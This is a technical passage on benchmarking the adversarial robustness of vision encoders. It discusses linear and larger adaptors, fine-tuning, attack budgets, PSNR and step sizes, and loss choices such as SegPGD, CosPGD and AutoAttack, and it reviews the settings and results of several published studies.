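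In segmentation tests by Çağatan and colleagues, eight frozen encoders with DeepLabV3+ all lost between 73% and 78% of their mIoU on PASCAL VOC, averaged over seven attacks. Because the encoders' robustness varied much more on ImageNet, they suspect that the segmentation attacks mainly exploited the decoder.

The attacks may instead have been too strong to separate the encoders. Two of the seven attacks, Alma and DAG, pushed every encoder's mIoU below 1 per cent, too low for any difference to show. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to attack the same encoders under the same budget, once with a linear adaptor attached and once with DeepLabV3+. Çağatan and colleagues used only DeepLabV3+, the larger decoder, for segmentation.

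Their object-detection results give a better reason to worry about large adaptors. Barlow Twins and VICReg, two self-supervised encoders, are almost equally robust on ImageNet, with average attacked accuracies of 36.5 and 37.0. The researchers attached a Faster R-CNN detection network to each frozen encoder and tested it on INRIA Person, a set of photographs of people. Both reached a clean score of 88.4, but under attack Barlow Twins averaged 21.9 and VICReg 14.0. The gap could come from a difference between the encoders that classification didn't reveal, or from different weaknesses that the two detectors acquired in training, and one figure for each encoder isn't enough to tell which.

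For these reasons, a benchmark should use linear adaptors for its main results. It could also report results with one larger decoder, the same for every encoder, because real applications often use such decoders and their users need to know how the whole system behaves. *Who Needs Labels?* has an intermediate option, a decoder with a single attention layer that learns which patch tokens to use. That adaptor also reads tokens from the encoder's last four layers, so it isn't directly comparable to a linear layer that reads only the final layer.

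### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Many developers fine-tune the encoder as well as the adaptor. This produces a new encoder for each task, and its robustness can differ from the original's. Çağatan and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC with and without fine-tuning the encoder. The table gives mIoU in per cent, with attacked scores averaged over the seven attacks.

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, attacked | Unfrozen, clean | Unfrozen, attacked |
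|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 76.9 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 14.8 |
| BYOL | 76.7 | 19.0 | 70.4 | 16.6 |
| DINO | 77.0 | 18.8 | 71.7 | 16.4 |
| MoCoV3 | 76.2 | 19.8 | 71.3 | 16.7 |
| SimCLR | 75.6 | 19.3 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| SwAV | 76.5 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 16.7 |
| VICReg | 77.9 | 20.5 | 70.3 | 15.0 |
| Supervised | 74.2 | 16.5 | 77.4 | 18.7 |

The seven self-supervised encoders did better when frozen, on both clean and attacked images. The supervised encoder did better unfrozen, but Çağatan and colleagues had trouble reproducing that model and used a ready-made one from MMSegmentation, a public software library. The supervised encoder's two results therefore differ in training procedure as well as in whether the encoder was frozen.

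The frozen encoders' advantage under attack is weaker than the averages suggest. For every self-supervised encoder, more than half of the advantage comes from a single attack, Asma, which barely affected the frozen models. SimCLR scored 70.4 under Asma when frozen and 32.1 when unfrozen. Under PGD alone, four of the seven self-supervised encoders did slightly better unfrozen and three did slightly better frozen, with no gap larger than 1.5 points. These gaps are uncertain because BYOL and DINO have identical PGD figures on both published metrics in the frozen results, which may be a copying error.

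The clean scores are also odd. Fine-tuning usually improves clean performance, but here it lowered the self-supervised encoders' scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The training settings may not have suited unfrozen encoders, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how fine-tuning performs when done well.

On classification, fine-tuning changed which encoders looked robust. The change was clearest on CIFAR10 under FGSM, where SwAV lost the most accuracy of the eight encoders (79%) when frozen with a linear adaptor but the least (17%) after fine-tuning. The supervised encoder went from losing the least (53%) to losing the most (35%). FGSM is a weak attack, but results for the wider set of attacks on individual images were similar. Across the eight encoders, the rank correlation between losses on ImageNet and losses on other classification datasets was 0.79 with linear adaptors and 0.12 after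 fine-tuning. A ranking of frozen encoders is therefore a poor guide for a developer who intends to fine-tune.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, followed robustness during training. They started from one Base-size vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million labelled images, and compared seven strategies. At the extremes were linear probing, which trains only a linear adaptor, and full fine-tuning, which trains everything. The other five train a small number of weights inside the encoder:

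- BitFit trains only the encoder's constants.
- LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers.
- Adapter (a method with an unfortunate name, unrelated to the adaptors discussed here) inserts small trainable layers into the encoder.
- Compacter is a more economical version of Adapter.
- IA3 learns factors that rescale values inside the encoder.

They used six datasets, five for adversarial attacks and one for ordinary changes in image style, such as from photographs to sketches. The attack was PGD with 15 steps and ε = 1/255, an eighth of the limit Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed.

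Robustness rose early in training and then fell. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near update 400 and fell to about 10% by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses what it learned in pretraining and later picks up fragile patterns that help on clean images. Whatever the cause, two evaluators who stop training at different points can report very different robustness for the same encoder, so a benchmark needs to specify a stopping rule as well as a learning rate.

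To compare strategies, they plotted clean accuracy against attacked accuracy at many stages of training. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better combination of accuracy and robustness.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | BitFit | LoRA | Adapter | Compacter | IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
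| CIFAR10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech256 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues write that linear probing and full fine-tuning do poorly on all five datasets, but the table only partly supports this. Full fine-tuning ranks fourth of the seven methods on CIFAR10, and Adapter has the smallest area on Caltech256 and CUB200. Linear probing is behind full fine-tuning on every dataset, but usually not by much.

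Linear adaptors can still be a reasonable choice for a benchmark despite these results, because a benchmark has to measure the encoder before anyone changes it. If a benchmark also lists fine-tuned versions, it should state the fine-tuning strategy, number of updates and stopping rule for each.

### Attacks carried over to fine-tuned copies

An attacker who knows which public encoder a developer fine-tuned, but doesn't have the resulting weights, can create adversarial images using the public version and hope they also fool the private one. Pulfer and colleagues tested this with three Base-size encoders, tuning each on ImageNet using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They created adversarial images using each original encoder and tested them on its fine-tuned copies. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette in per cent.

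| Encoder | Attack | No tuning | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Representation | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Representation | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Representation | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Task | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave almost no protection because it keeps the original weights and adds only a small correction, so the tuned encoder still responds to most of the same changes in the image. Full tuning made the attacks largely ineffective. The fully tuned DINOv2 labelled more attacked images correctly than the original DINOv2 did clean images (90.5%).

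The experiment measures transfer, which is how well an attack made on one network works on another, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes an encoder robust. An attacker with the tuned weights would run PGD on the tuned network itself, and the table contains no such test. Li and colleagues did test direct attacks, and their fully tuned model ended training on Caltech256 with an attacked accuracy of only about 10%, even though ε was much smaller. They used a different encoder and dataset, but there is no reason to expect a fully tuned DINOv2 to keep anything near 92.4% under direct attack.

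A benchmark that includes fine-tuned encoders should attack each tuned copy directly and report transferred attacks, which require only the public encoder, in a separate column. The transfer results are still useful to developers who keep their tuned weights private. LoRA-tuned encoders do poorly even against these transferred attacks.

### What to publish about the adaptors

The trained adaptors' weights should be public so that other researchers can run stronger attacks on exactly the same networks. If they have to train new adaptors, a lower score could come from either the new adaptor or the new attack. The weights are small. For example, a linear layer for 1,000 classes on a Base encoder has 769,000 parameters and takes up about three megabytes.

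A written protocol is rarely enough to repeat an experiment exactly. Kowalczuk and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for their full settings, but it covers only the depth loss and the DeACL defence. The formula for the depth loss also appears to lack a square, without which the loss wouldn't be less sensitive to errors of overall scale, as they describe. Their code is public, as is the code for *Dithering Defense*, so readers can settle such questions there.

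Evaluators should also publish the spread of scores over repeated training and the random seeds, which determine an adaptor's starting weights and the order of its training images. Kowalczuk and colleagues report neither the spread nor the seeds. *Who Needs Labels?* gives the mean of two runs on one of its datasets, which is better than a single run, but two runs are too few to estimate the spread.

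Suppose five adaptors, trained on the same frozen encoder with different seeds, have attacked accuracies of 0.22, 0.27, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.22. The mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. If a second encoder averages 0.25 with the same spread, the difference of 0.02 is about as large as its standard error, so it isn't evidence that the second encoder is more robust. The evaluator has to attack each of the five adaptors separately. Reusing the images made for the first adaptor would measure transfer to the other four and make them look more robust than they are.

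Finally, readers need to know whether the adaptors saw attacked images during training. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) studies this in encoders that were already robust from pretraining. It reports that with a linear adaptor, most of the final robustness came from the encoder, and adversarial training at the adaptor stage contributed 13%. With the other fine-tuning methods, that stage contributed a significant share. Adversarial training of the adaptor therefore distorts the results less when the encoder stays frozen, but the encoder still gets credit for robustness that came from elsewhere.

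Using different adversarial losses for different encoders can also change their ranking. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks many encoders after linear probing with two losses, classic adversarial training and a variant called TRADES. Five encoders, each trained once with each loss, fill the top ten places, and their order is the same under either loss. But comparing ResNet-50 under classic training with the larger ConvNeXt-B under TRADES would put ConvNeXt-B slightly ahead, even though ResNet-50 leads when both use the same loss. A benchmark should train its main adaptors on clean images only. If it adds adversarially trained ones, it should use the same loss, ε and number of attack steps for every encoder and publish all three.

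## Giving the attacker the same budget on every task

After choosing the encoders and adaptors, the designer has to decide how strong an attacker to allow. Researchers usually summarise an attacker's strength with ε, but ε alone is a poor guide. Three studies attacked DINOv2 Small on PASCAL VOC segmentation. With ε = 8/255, Kowalczuk and colleagues cut the mIoU to 1 per cent, while Pulfer and colleagues cut it only to 9.2 per cent. *Dithering Defense* reported 10.5 per cent with ε = 3/255. The studies used different adaptors, which may explain part of the mismatch between ε and mIoU. But the two with similar scores also changed the images by a similar amount on average, despite their very different values of ε.

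### The published settings

The norm and ε define which changes to an image are allowed. The step size, the number of steps, the restarts and the gradient evaluations determine how thoroughly the attacker searches among those changes. A benchmark should use the same norm and ε for every task. The search has to be thorough enough on each task, but its settings can differ between tasks. PGD may need more steps on depth estimation than on classification, and an evaluator who stops both at step 20 would then make depth estimation look more robust than it is.

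| | Kowalczuk and colleagues | Pulfer and colleagues | *Dithering Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit ε | 8/255 | 8/255 | 3/255 |
| Steps | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Step size | 2/255 | 0.0004 (0.10/255) | 4ε/50 (0.24/255) |
| Steps × step size | 40/255 | 5.1/255 | 12/255 |
| Average change | No target | Target of 40 dB | Roughly 40 dB |
| Starting point | Random | Original image | Not stated |
| Rounding to whole pixel values | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

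None of the three papers mentions restarts. Kowalczuk and colleagues give full settings for the representation attack and for classification. They describe the segmentation settings only as similar and give none for depth estimation, so readers can't confirm that the attacker had the same budget on all three tasks.

### What equal ε does and does not equalise

Equal ε limits each colour value equally, but it doesn't fix how much the image changes overall. A common measure of the overall change is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

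PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS),

where RMS is the root mean square change on the scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Pulfer and colleagues print an equivalent formula with 255 as the peak value, but they define pixel values as running from 0 to 1. Anyone who implements it has to convert the changes to the 0–255 scale first.

| Change to the image | RMS change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
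| Every value moves by 8 | 8.00 | 30.1 dB |
| Every value moves by a random amount between −8 and 8 | 4.62 | 34.8 dB |
| Every value moves by 3 | 3.00 | 38.6 dB |
| Any change at 35 dB | 4.53 | 35.0 dB |
| Any change at 40 dB | 2.55 | 40.0 dB |
| Any change at 45 dB | 1.43 | 45.0 dB |

An attacker limited only by ε = 8/255 can make an RMS change about three times as large as one who must also stay at 40 dB. This is the main difference between the first two columns of the settings table, although both have 8/255 in the top row.

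A PSNR target with a cap of 8/255 isn't equivalent to ε = 3/255. At 40 dB, the attacker could change a tenth of the colour values by 8 and leave the rest alone, which ε = 3/255 forbids. But ε = 3/255 allows the attacker to change every value by 3, which lowers the PSNR slightly below 40 dB. A benchmark can use ε as its limit and also report the PSNR that each attack reached on each task, because attacks on different tasks may use different amounts of the permitted range.

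The evaluator should also always define ε and the step size on the original pixel scale, because encoders normalise images differently. Before an image enters an encoder, the software subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for DINOv2 and 0.5 for SigLIP. If an evaluator applied ε = 8/255 after this step, the limit on the original scale would be about 1.8/255 for DINOv2 and 4/255 for SigLIP.

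### Checking that the attack can reach the limit

In PGD with sign steps, T steps of size α can move a value by at most T · α, so crossing the full permitted range requires T · α to be at least 2ε. The settings used by Kowalczuk and colleagues and in *Dithering Defense* both meet this condition, allowing movements of 40/255 across a range of 16/255 and 12/255 across a range of 6/255, respectively. Fifty sign steps of 0.0004, as in the study by Pulfer and colleagues, would move a value by at most 5.1/255, so an attack that started from the original image could not reach its limit of 8/255.

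Pulfer and colleagues may not have used sign steps, though. The algorithm in their paper multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, which would make the distance depend on the size of the gradients. But this algorithm can't be exactly what they ran. It starts from the original image and lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked and original representations, which is how closely they point in the same direction. At the start the two representations are identical, so the similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The image would barely change unless the attack had a random start or used sign steps, which turn tiny numerical errors into full-sized moves.

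Sign steps would fit the main results, because 40 dB requires an RMS change of 2.55/255 and fifty steps can move each value by up to 5.1/255. They don't fit a supplementary experiment at 32 dB, because even if every value moved by the full 5.1/255, the PSNR would only fall to 34.0 dB. For that experiment, the researchers must have changed the settings, scaled up the finished perturbations or used a different step rule. Their code is public, and a designer who wants to copy this budget should check the step rule there first.

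Step size can change an attack's result a great deal even when the other settings stay the same. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran the DAG attack with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.003, up to 200 steps and ε = 8/255. One target was a street-scene segmentation network that other researchers had trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Its mIoU, averaged over individual images, was 49.6 per cent on clean images, 45.3 under DAG with the smaller step and 20.8 with the larger. Their best single attack reduced it to 0.6. An evaluator who had run only DAG with the smaller step would have reported that the network was highly robust.

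### Steps, restarts and gradient evaluations

To test whether an attack has enough steps, evaluators can double the number until the score stops getting worse. They have to repeat this for each task. If accuracy is the same after 50 and 100 steps but depth error is still rising, depth estimation needs the longer attack.

Published depth results show why this check is worthwhile. For DINOv2 Small on NYU-Depth, Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the RMSE to 2.60 with ε = 8/255, but *Dithering Defense* reports more than twice that error, 6.41, with a smaller limit of ε = 3/255. The two studies used different adaptors, losses and numbers of steps, so the cause is uncertain. Twenty steps with the first study's loss may have been far from the worst case.

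A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random starting point, and the evaluator keeps the most damaging result for each image. If one run fools the model on a given image with probability 0.6, and runs are independent, at least one of three runs will fool it with probability 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. Restarts don't help when the attack always starts from the original image and has no other randomness.

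Running several different attacks also makes the attacker stronger. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most successful. On one adversarially trained network, the best single attack reduced mIoU to 17.2 per cent, and the combination reduced it to 15.9 per cent. If a benchmark runs ten attacks on segmentation and one on depth estimation, the attacker has more chances on segmentation, even with the same ε and number of steps.

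Attacks with the same number of steps can also need different amounts of computation. *Dithering Defense* gives PGD and SIA (the structure invariant attack) fifty steps each. A PGD step needs one gradient evaluation, which is one forward and one backward pass through the network. An SIA step averages the gradients of several randomly transformed copies of the image. With 20 copies, for example, fifty steps would take 1,000 gradient evaluations. The extra computation doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. The paper describes its attacks as increasing in strength up to SIA, but PGD did more damage to DINOv2 when there was no defence, cutting its mIoU to 10.5 per cent, compared with 21.3 for SIA. SIA uses its extra gradients to make changes that survive image processing, which helps little when the image isn't processed. A benchmark should therefore report both the number of steps and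 the number of gradient evaluations.

### Image resolution

Classification usually runs on small images and dense tasks on larger ones. The ℓ2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If all n colour values change by ε, it equals ε√n. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 change is

- 224 × 224 pixels: (8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2
- 518 × 518 pixels: (8/255) · √804,972 ≈ 28.1

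This doesn't mean the attacker on the larger image is 2.3 times as strong. If an encoder begins by averaging every 2 × 2 block of pixels into one, adding 8/255 to all four pixels of a block moves the average by 8/255, as if the attacker had changed the corresponding pixel of a smaller image. The ℓ2 norm has doubled, but the rest of the encoder receives the same input. But real encoders don't simply average, and a larger image lets the attacker use finer patterns, so some advantage may remain.

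Fixing the ℓ2 norm would overcorrect for this. An attacker who changes every value in the 518-pixel image by the same amount could change each by only about 3.5/255 to keep the norm at 12.2. Equal ε is the better default across resolutions, and PSNR is also comparable because it averages over all values.

The evaluator must also decide whether to resize images before or after the attack. A 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and enlarging it to 224 × 224 before the attack gives the attacker 49 times as many to change. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked encoders on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 but don't give the resolution at which they added the changes. Attacking before the enlargement is more realistic, because an attacker would normally supply the original file and not the encoder's internal copy.

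### Attacking crops or whole images

When evaluators use overlapping windows for segmentation, the attacker can perturb each window separately or the whole image at once. If an image 768 pixels wide and 512 high is covered by two 512-pixel square windows, they overlap in a strip 256 pixels wide, a third of the image.

If the evaluator attacks each crop separately, a pixel in the strip can get two different changes. A value of 120 might become 128 in the left crop and 112 in the right. Both are legal with ε = 8/255, but no single image can contain both. When the evaluator averages the two crops' class scores, the result doesn't correspond to any image the attacker could submit, and the attack may look stronger than it is. Averaging the two changes instead would produce a legal image, but the changes could cancel out and weaken the attack.

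The sound method is to keep one perturbed image, run the model on all its windows, combine their scores as in the clean evaluation, and backpropagate through the whole procedure. This takes more memory if all the windows stay loaded at once. If the windows don't overlap, the choice of method hardly matters, because each pixel affects only one window's scores.

Kowalczuk and colleagues don't say which version they attacked. Halmosi and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking whole images, which for PASCAL VOC they scaled to 512 pixels on the longer side. They note that earlier studies cropped the images or divided them into overlapping tiles, which partly explains why their own measurements differ from the published ones.

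### Rounding to real pixel values

An attack computes fractional changes to pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. Pulfer and colleagues rounded every attacked image, saved it as a PNG file and loaded it again before scoring it. This is good practice because it tests images that somebody could send.

Rounding moves each value by up to 0.5, with an RMS error of about 0.29. The RMS error is about 11% of the RMS change at 40 dB but less than 4% of a full change of 8, so rounding matters more for weak attacks. With ε = 1/255, the limit that Li and colleagues used, each colour value has only three allowed settings, and rounding removes a change of 0.4.

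Rounding can also push a change over the limit. Halmosi and colleagues mention that their networks were adversarially trained with ε = 0.03, which is 7.65 on the 0–255 scale. A change of 7.65 rounds up to 8, which exceeds the limit. Choosing ε as a whole number divided by 255 prevents this.

### Floor effects

At ε = 8/255, nearly every undefended encoder scores close to zero. Under Kowalczuk and colleagues' task attacks, all three undefended encoders had an accuracy of 0.00 on all three classification datasets, and their mIoU was between 0.00 and 0.06. The differences in mIoU are too small to support a ranking. DINO scored higher than the two DINOv2 encoders on CityScapes (0.06 compared with 0.01 and 0.00) but lower on PASCAL VOC (0.00 compared with 0.01 for both).

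Lowering ε to 3/255 can still leave scores on some tasks near zero. In *Dithering Defense*, PGD at this budget reduced classification accuracy to 0.00 per cent and retrieval precision to 0.46 per cent. Retrieval precision stayed below 1.6 per cent for the Small, Base and Large DINOv2 encoders under all three attacks. Only segmentation, at 10.5 per cent, stayed clearly above zero. A designer using only this budget might conclude that segmentation is the most robust task, when the attack could have been far stronger than necessary to defeat classification.

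Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma at three strengths, so their results come closer to what a benchmark needs. CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with human-written captions, and the last two columns give accuracy on questions about images.

| PSNR | RMS change | CIDEr | Yes/no questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 131.4 | 95.9 | 72.5 |
| 45 dB | 1.43/255 | 33.0 | 83.4 | 50.6 |
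| 40 dB | 2.55/255 | 16.4 | 76.0 | 38.7 |
| 35 dB | 4.53/255 | 3.6 | 67.5 | 25.6 |

Captioning scores fell by three quarters at the weakest attack setting and almost to zero at the strongest. Yes/no accuracy fell gradually and stayed above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on balanced questions. No single attack strength would have been informative for both tasks.

### Sweeping over ε

In a sweep, the evaluator repeats the attack at several values of ε and plots the score against ε. For undefended encoders, most of the useful range probably lies below 3/255. Li and colleagues still measured accuracies between about 10% and 25% at 1/255. A reasonable set of values is 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which includes the 4/255 used in DeACL's training. Values below 1/255 help distinguish between fragile encoders, but rounding the attacked images to 8-bit pixel values would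 remove or enlarge the changes, so these attacks are useful as a diagnostic but not realistic.

The step size has to shrink with ε. With ε = 0.5/255, a step of 2/255 would move every value from one limit to the other. *Dithering Defense* uses α = 4ε/50 for fifty steps, so the step size scales with ε and the attack can always cross the full range twice.

The following invented accuracies show how to read the result.

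| ε × 255 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encoder B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A test at 8/255 alone would show no difference. The sweep shows that A is better on clean images and B is better under every attack up to 4/255. A drops to half its clean accuracy at about 0.76/255 and B at about 1.19/255, so the attacker needs a limit about 1.6 times as large to halve B's accuracy. If the curves crossed in the middle, the ranking would depend on ε, so the evaluator would have to publish both curves.

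The curve is also a check on the attack. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a thorough attack can't do less damage at the larger limit. If accuracy rises with ε, the search has failed. At ε = 128/255 the attacker can turn any photograph uniform grey, so accuracy under a thorough attack can't be better than guessing. If an encoder still does well there, it is probably hindering the search without being robust.

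### Computing cost

The number of gradient evaluations for one encoder, one task and one value of ε is

images × crops × steps × restarts × attacks.

This assumes one evaluation per step, so attacks such as SIA need an extra factor for the number of copies. With 1,000 images per task, 50 steps, 3 restarts and 2 attacks, classification and depth estimation each need 300,000 evaluations because they use one crop. Segmentation uses two crops and needs 600,000. The total is 1.2 million for one encoder at one ε, 7.2 million for six values of ε, and 36 million for five encoders at all six values. A GPU that runs 100 evaluations a second would take 100 hours to complete all 36 million.

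Repeating everything for five trained adaptors per task would take 500 hours. If one of the two attacks is a representation attack, the evaluator can run it once and reuse its images for all five adaptors, because that attack doesn't involve them. This reduces the total to 300 hours. Higher resolution also makes each evaluation take much longer, because a 518-pixel image gives DINOv2 more than five times as many patch tokens as a 224-pixel one.

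The published studies use very different attack budgets. Kowalczuk and colleagues' settings give each attack 20 evaluations per image. Halmosi and colleagues state limits of 200 or 300 steps for eight of their ten attacks, which add up to as many as 2,000 evaluations per image.

Evaluators can save some of this work without weakening the attack. In classification, an image that has already fooled the model needs no more restarts and counts as a successful attack at every larger ε. For dense tasks, the evaluator can start the attack at 4/255 from the adversarial image found at 2/255. If the attack still takes too much computation, using fewer images is better than using fewer steps. At an accuracy of 0.5, going from 1,000 images to 250 raises the standard error from about 0.016 to 0.032, which the evaluator can report. Cutting steps makes every encoder look more robust by an unknown amount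 that may differ between tasks.

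## Choosing an attack for each kind of output

An attack with plenty of steps can still fail if it maximizes an unsuitable loss. Accuracy and mIoU change only when a predicted label changes. A tiny change to a colour value usually doesn't change any label, so the gradient of these metrics is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to maximize a smoother substitute, often the loss used to train the adaptor. A higher substitute loss doesn't always mean a worse score on the reported metric, and the mismatch takes a different form for each kind of output.

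| Output | Loss the attacker climbs | Reported metric | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | The loss can rise while the label stays correct |
| A class for each pixel | Average cross-entropy over pixels | mIoU | Pixels that are already wrong keep adding to the loss |
| A depth for each pixel | Error in the logarithm of depth | RMSE | The loss mostly ignores errors of overall scale |
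| Boxes around objects | The detector's training loss | Mean average precision | The metric depends on matching and ranking boxes |
| A ranking of pictures | Similarity between representations | Mean average precision | Only a change of order counts |
| A caption | Negative log-probability of a reference caption | CIDEr | A different caption may also be correct |

### Classification

PGD on cross-entropy can make a classifier look more robust than it is, because the loss can rise without changing the predicted label. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can reach either of two images. On image A, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. On image B, it gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.46 and 0.09. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.40 = 0.92 for A and −ln 0.45 = 0.80 for B. PGD therefore selects A, which the model still classifies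 correctly, over B, which the model misclassifies.

Very large class scores cause a different problem, because they can shrink the gradient to zero. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If the correct score leads by 2, then 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying all of a linear adaptor's weights and constants by 100 changes none of its predictions, but the lead becomes 200 and 1 − p falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient rounds to zero and PGD never moves the image. The classifier would seem immune, although the same images fool it as before.

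Kowalczuk and colleagues evidently avoided this problem on their undefended encoders, since cross-entropy PGD cut the encoders' accuracy to 0.00. The same attack left the DeACL copy of DINO with an accuracy of 0.23 on STL10, which a stronger attack might lower.

The usual stronger standard is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 and which the RobustBench leaderboard uses. It combines four attacks:

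- APGD on cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size during the search, so the evaluator can't choose a poor one.
- APGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

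In its basic form, DLR is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is negative while the prediction is correct and positive once it is wrong. For the two images above, it is −1.00 for A and +0.01 for B, so the attacker now prefers the image that the model gets wrong. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, because the factor cancels. The formula needs at least three classes, so an evaluator can't use it on a yes/no task.

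AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it, so a test can take hours. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100 GPU to test one large, defended classifier on 1,000 images. An undefended encoder would take far less time, because the first attack succeeds on most images and the other attacks can skip them.

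Wang and colleagues propose a measure that needs less compute. It takes one gradient per image and compares where the image has edges with where the model is most sensitive. Its rankings agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs of models, averaged over eight test conditions, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator could use it to decide which encoders to attack first, but it misorders too many pairs to replace the attack. Wang and colleagues also caution that AutoAttack and 50-step PGD are strong references but don't give the true robustness.

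### Segmentation

The obvious loss for attacking a segmentation model is the average cross-entropy over all pixels, but the attacker can keep increasing it through pixels that are already wrong. Suppose the model labels 60 of an image's 100 pixels correctly, with a mean loss of 0.5, and 40 incorrectly, with a mean loss of 3. The correct pixels contribute 60 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.30 to the average, and the incorrect ones contribute 40 × 3 / 100 = 1.20. The incorrect pixels therefore account for 80% of the loss, although increasing their loss further cannot lower the mIoU unless their predicted labels change again.

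The imbalance is somewhat smaller in the gradient of the loss, which PGD follows. At a pixel with a loss of 0.5, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.61, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 0.39. At a pixel with a loss of 3, the size is 0.95. If every pixel had its group's mean loss, the misclassified pixels would supply 62% of the total gradient size (38.0 of 61.6).

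SegPGD, the attack that Kowalczuk and colleagues used, gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1 − λ)/(HW) · Σ_correct Lⱼ + λ/(HW) · Σ_wrong Lₖ.

Here Lⱼ and Lₖ are the cross-entropies of single pixels, H and W are the height and width of the image, and λ starts at zero and rises by the same amount at every step. At each step, the attack re-sorts the pixels into those classified correctly and those classified wrongly. For the 100-pixel image, the weights have the following effect.

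| | From correct pixels | From wrong pixels | Wrong pixels' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 | 1.20 | 80% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 31% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 57% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 80% |

At the first step, the attack targets only the 60 correct pixels and ignores the 40 wrong ones. Later steps also give weight to wrong pixels, partly to stop them from becoming correct again. At λ = 0.5, both groups have the same weight, and the loss is half the plain average.

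Published descriptions differ on how far λ should rise. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that the two groups count about equally in the late steps, which implies a final value near 0.5. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* describes wrong pixels as having the larger weight in the late steps, which would require λ to pass 0.5. An evaluator who uses SegPGD should therefore publish the λ schedule.

CosPGD needs no schedule. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the first class is correct for two pixels, whose predicted probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Their similarities are 0.88 and 0.06, so weighting reduces their losses from 0.51 and 3.00 to 0.45 and 0.17. The misclassified second pixel's share of the total loss falls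 from 85% to 27%. The weight changes smoothly with the model's confidence, whereas SegPGD changes a pixel's weight abruptly when its predicted label changes.

Neither method accounts for class size, although mIoU gives every class equal weight. Consider an image with 95 road pixels and 5 car pixels, all labelled correctly. If an attack causes the five car pixels to be labelled road, the IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for car, and the mIoU is 0.48. If it instead causes five road pixels to be labelled car, the mIoU is 0.72. Both attacks mislabel five pixels, but the first lowers mIoU much more.

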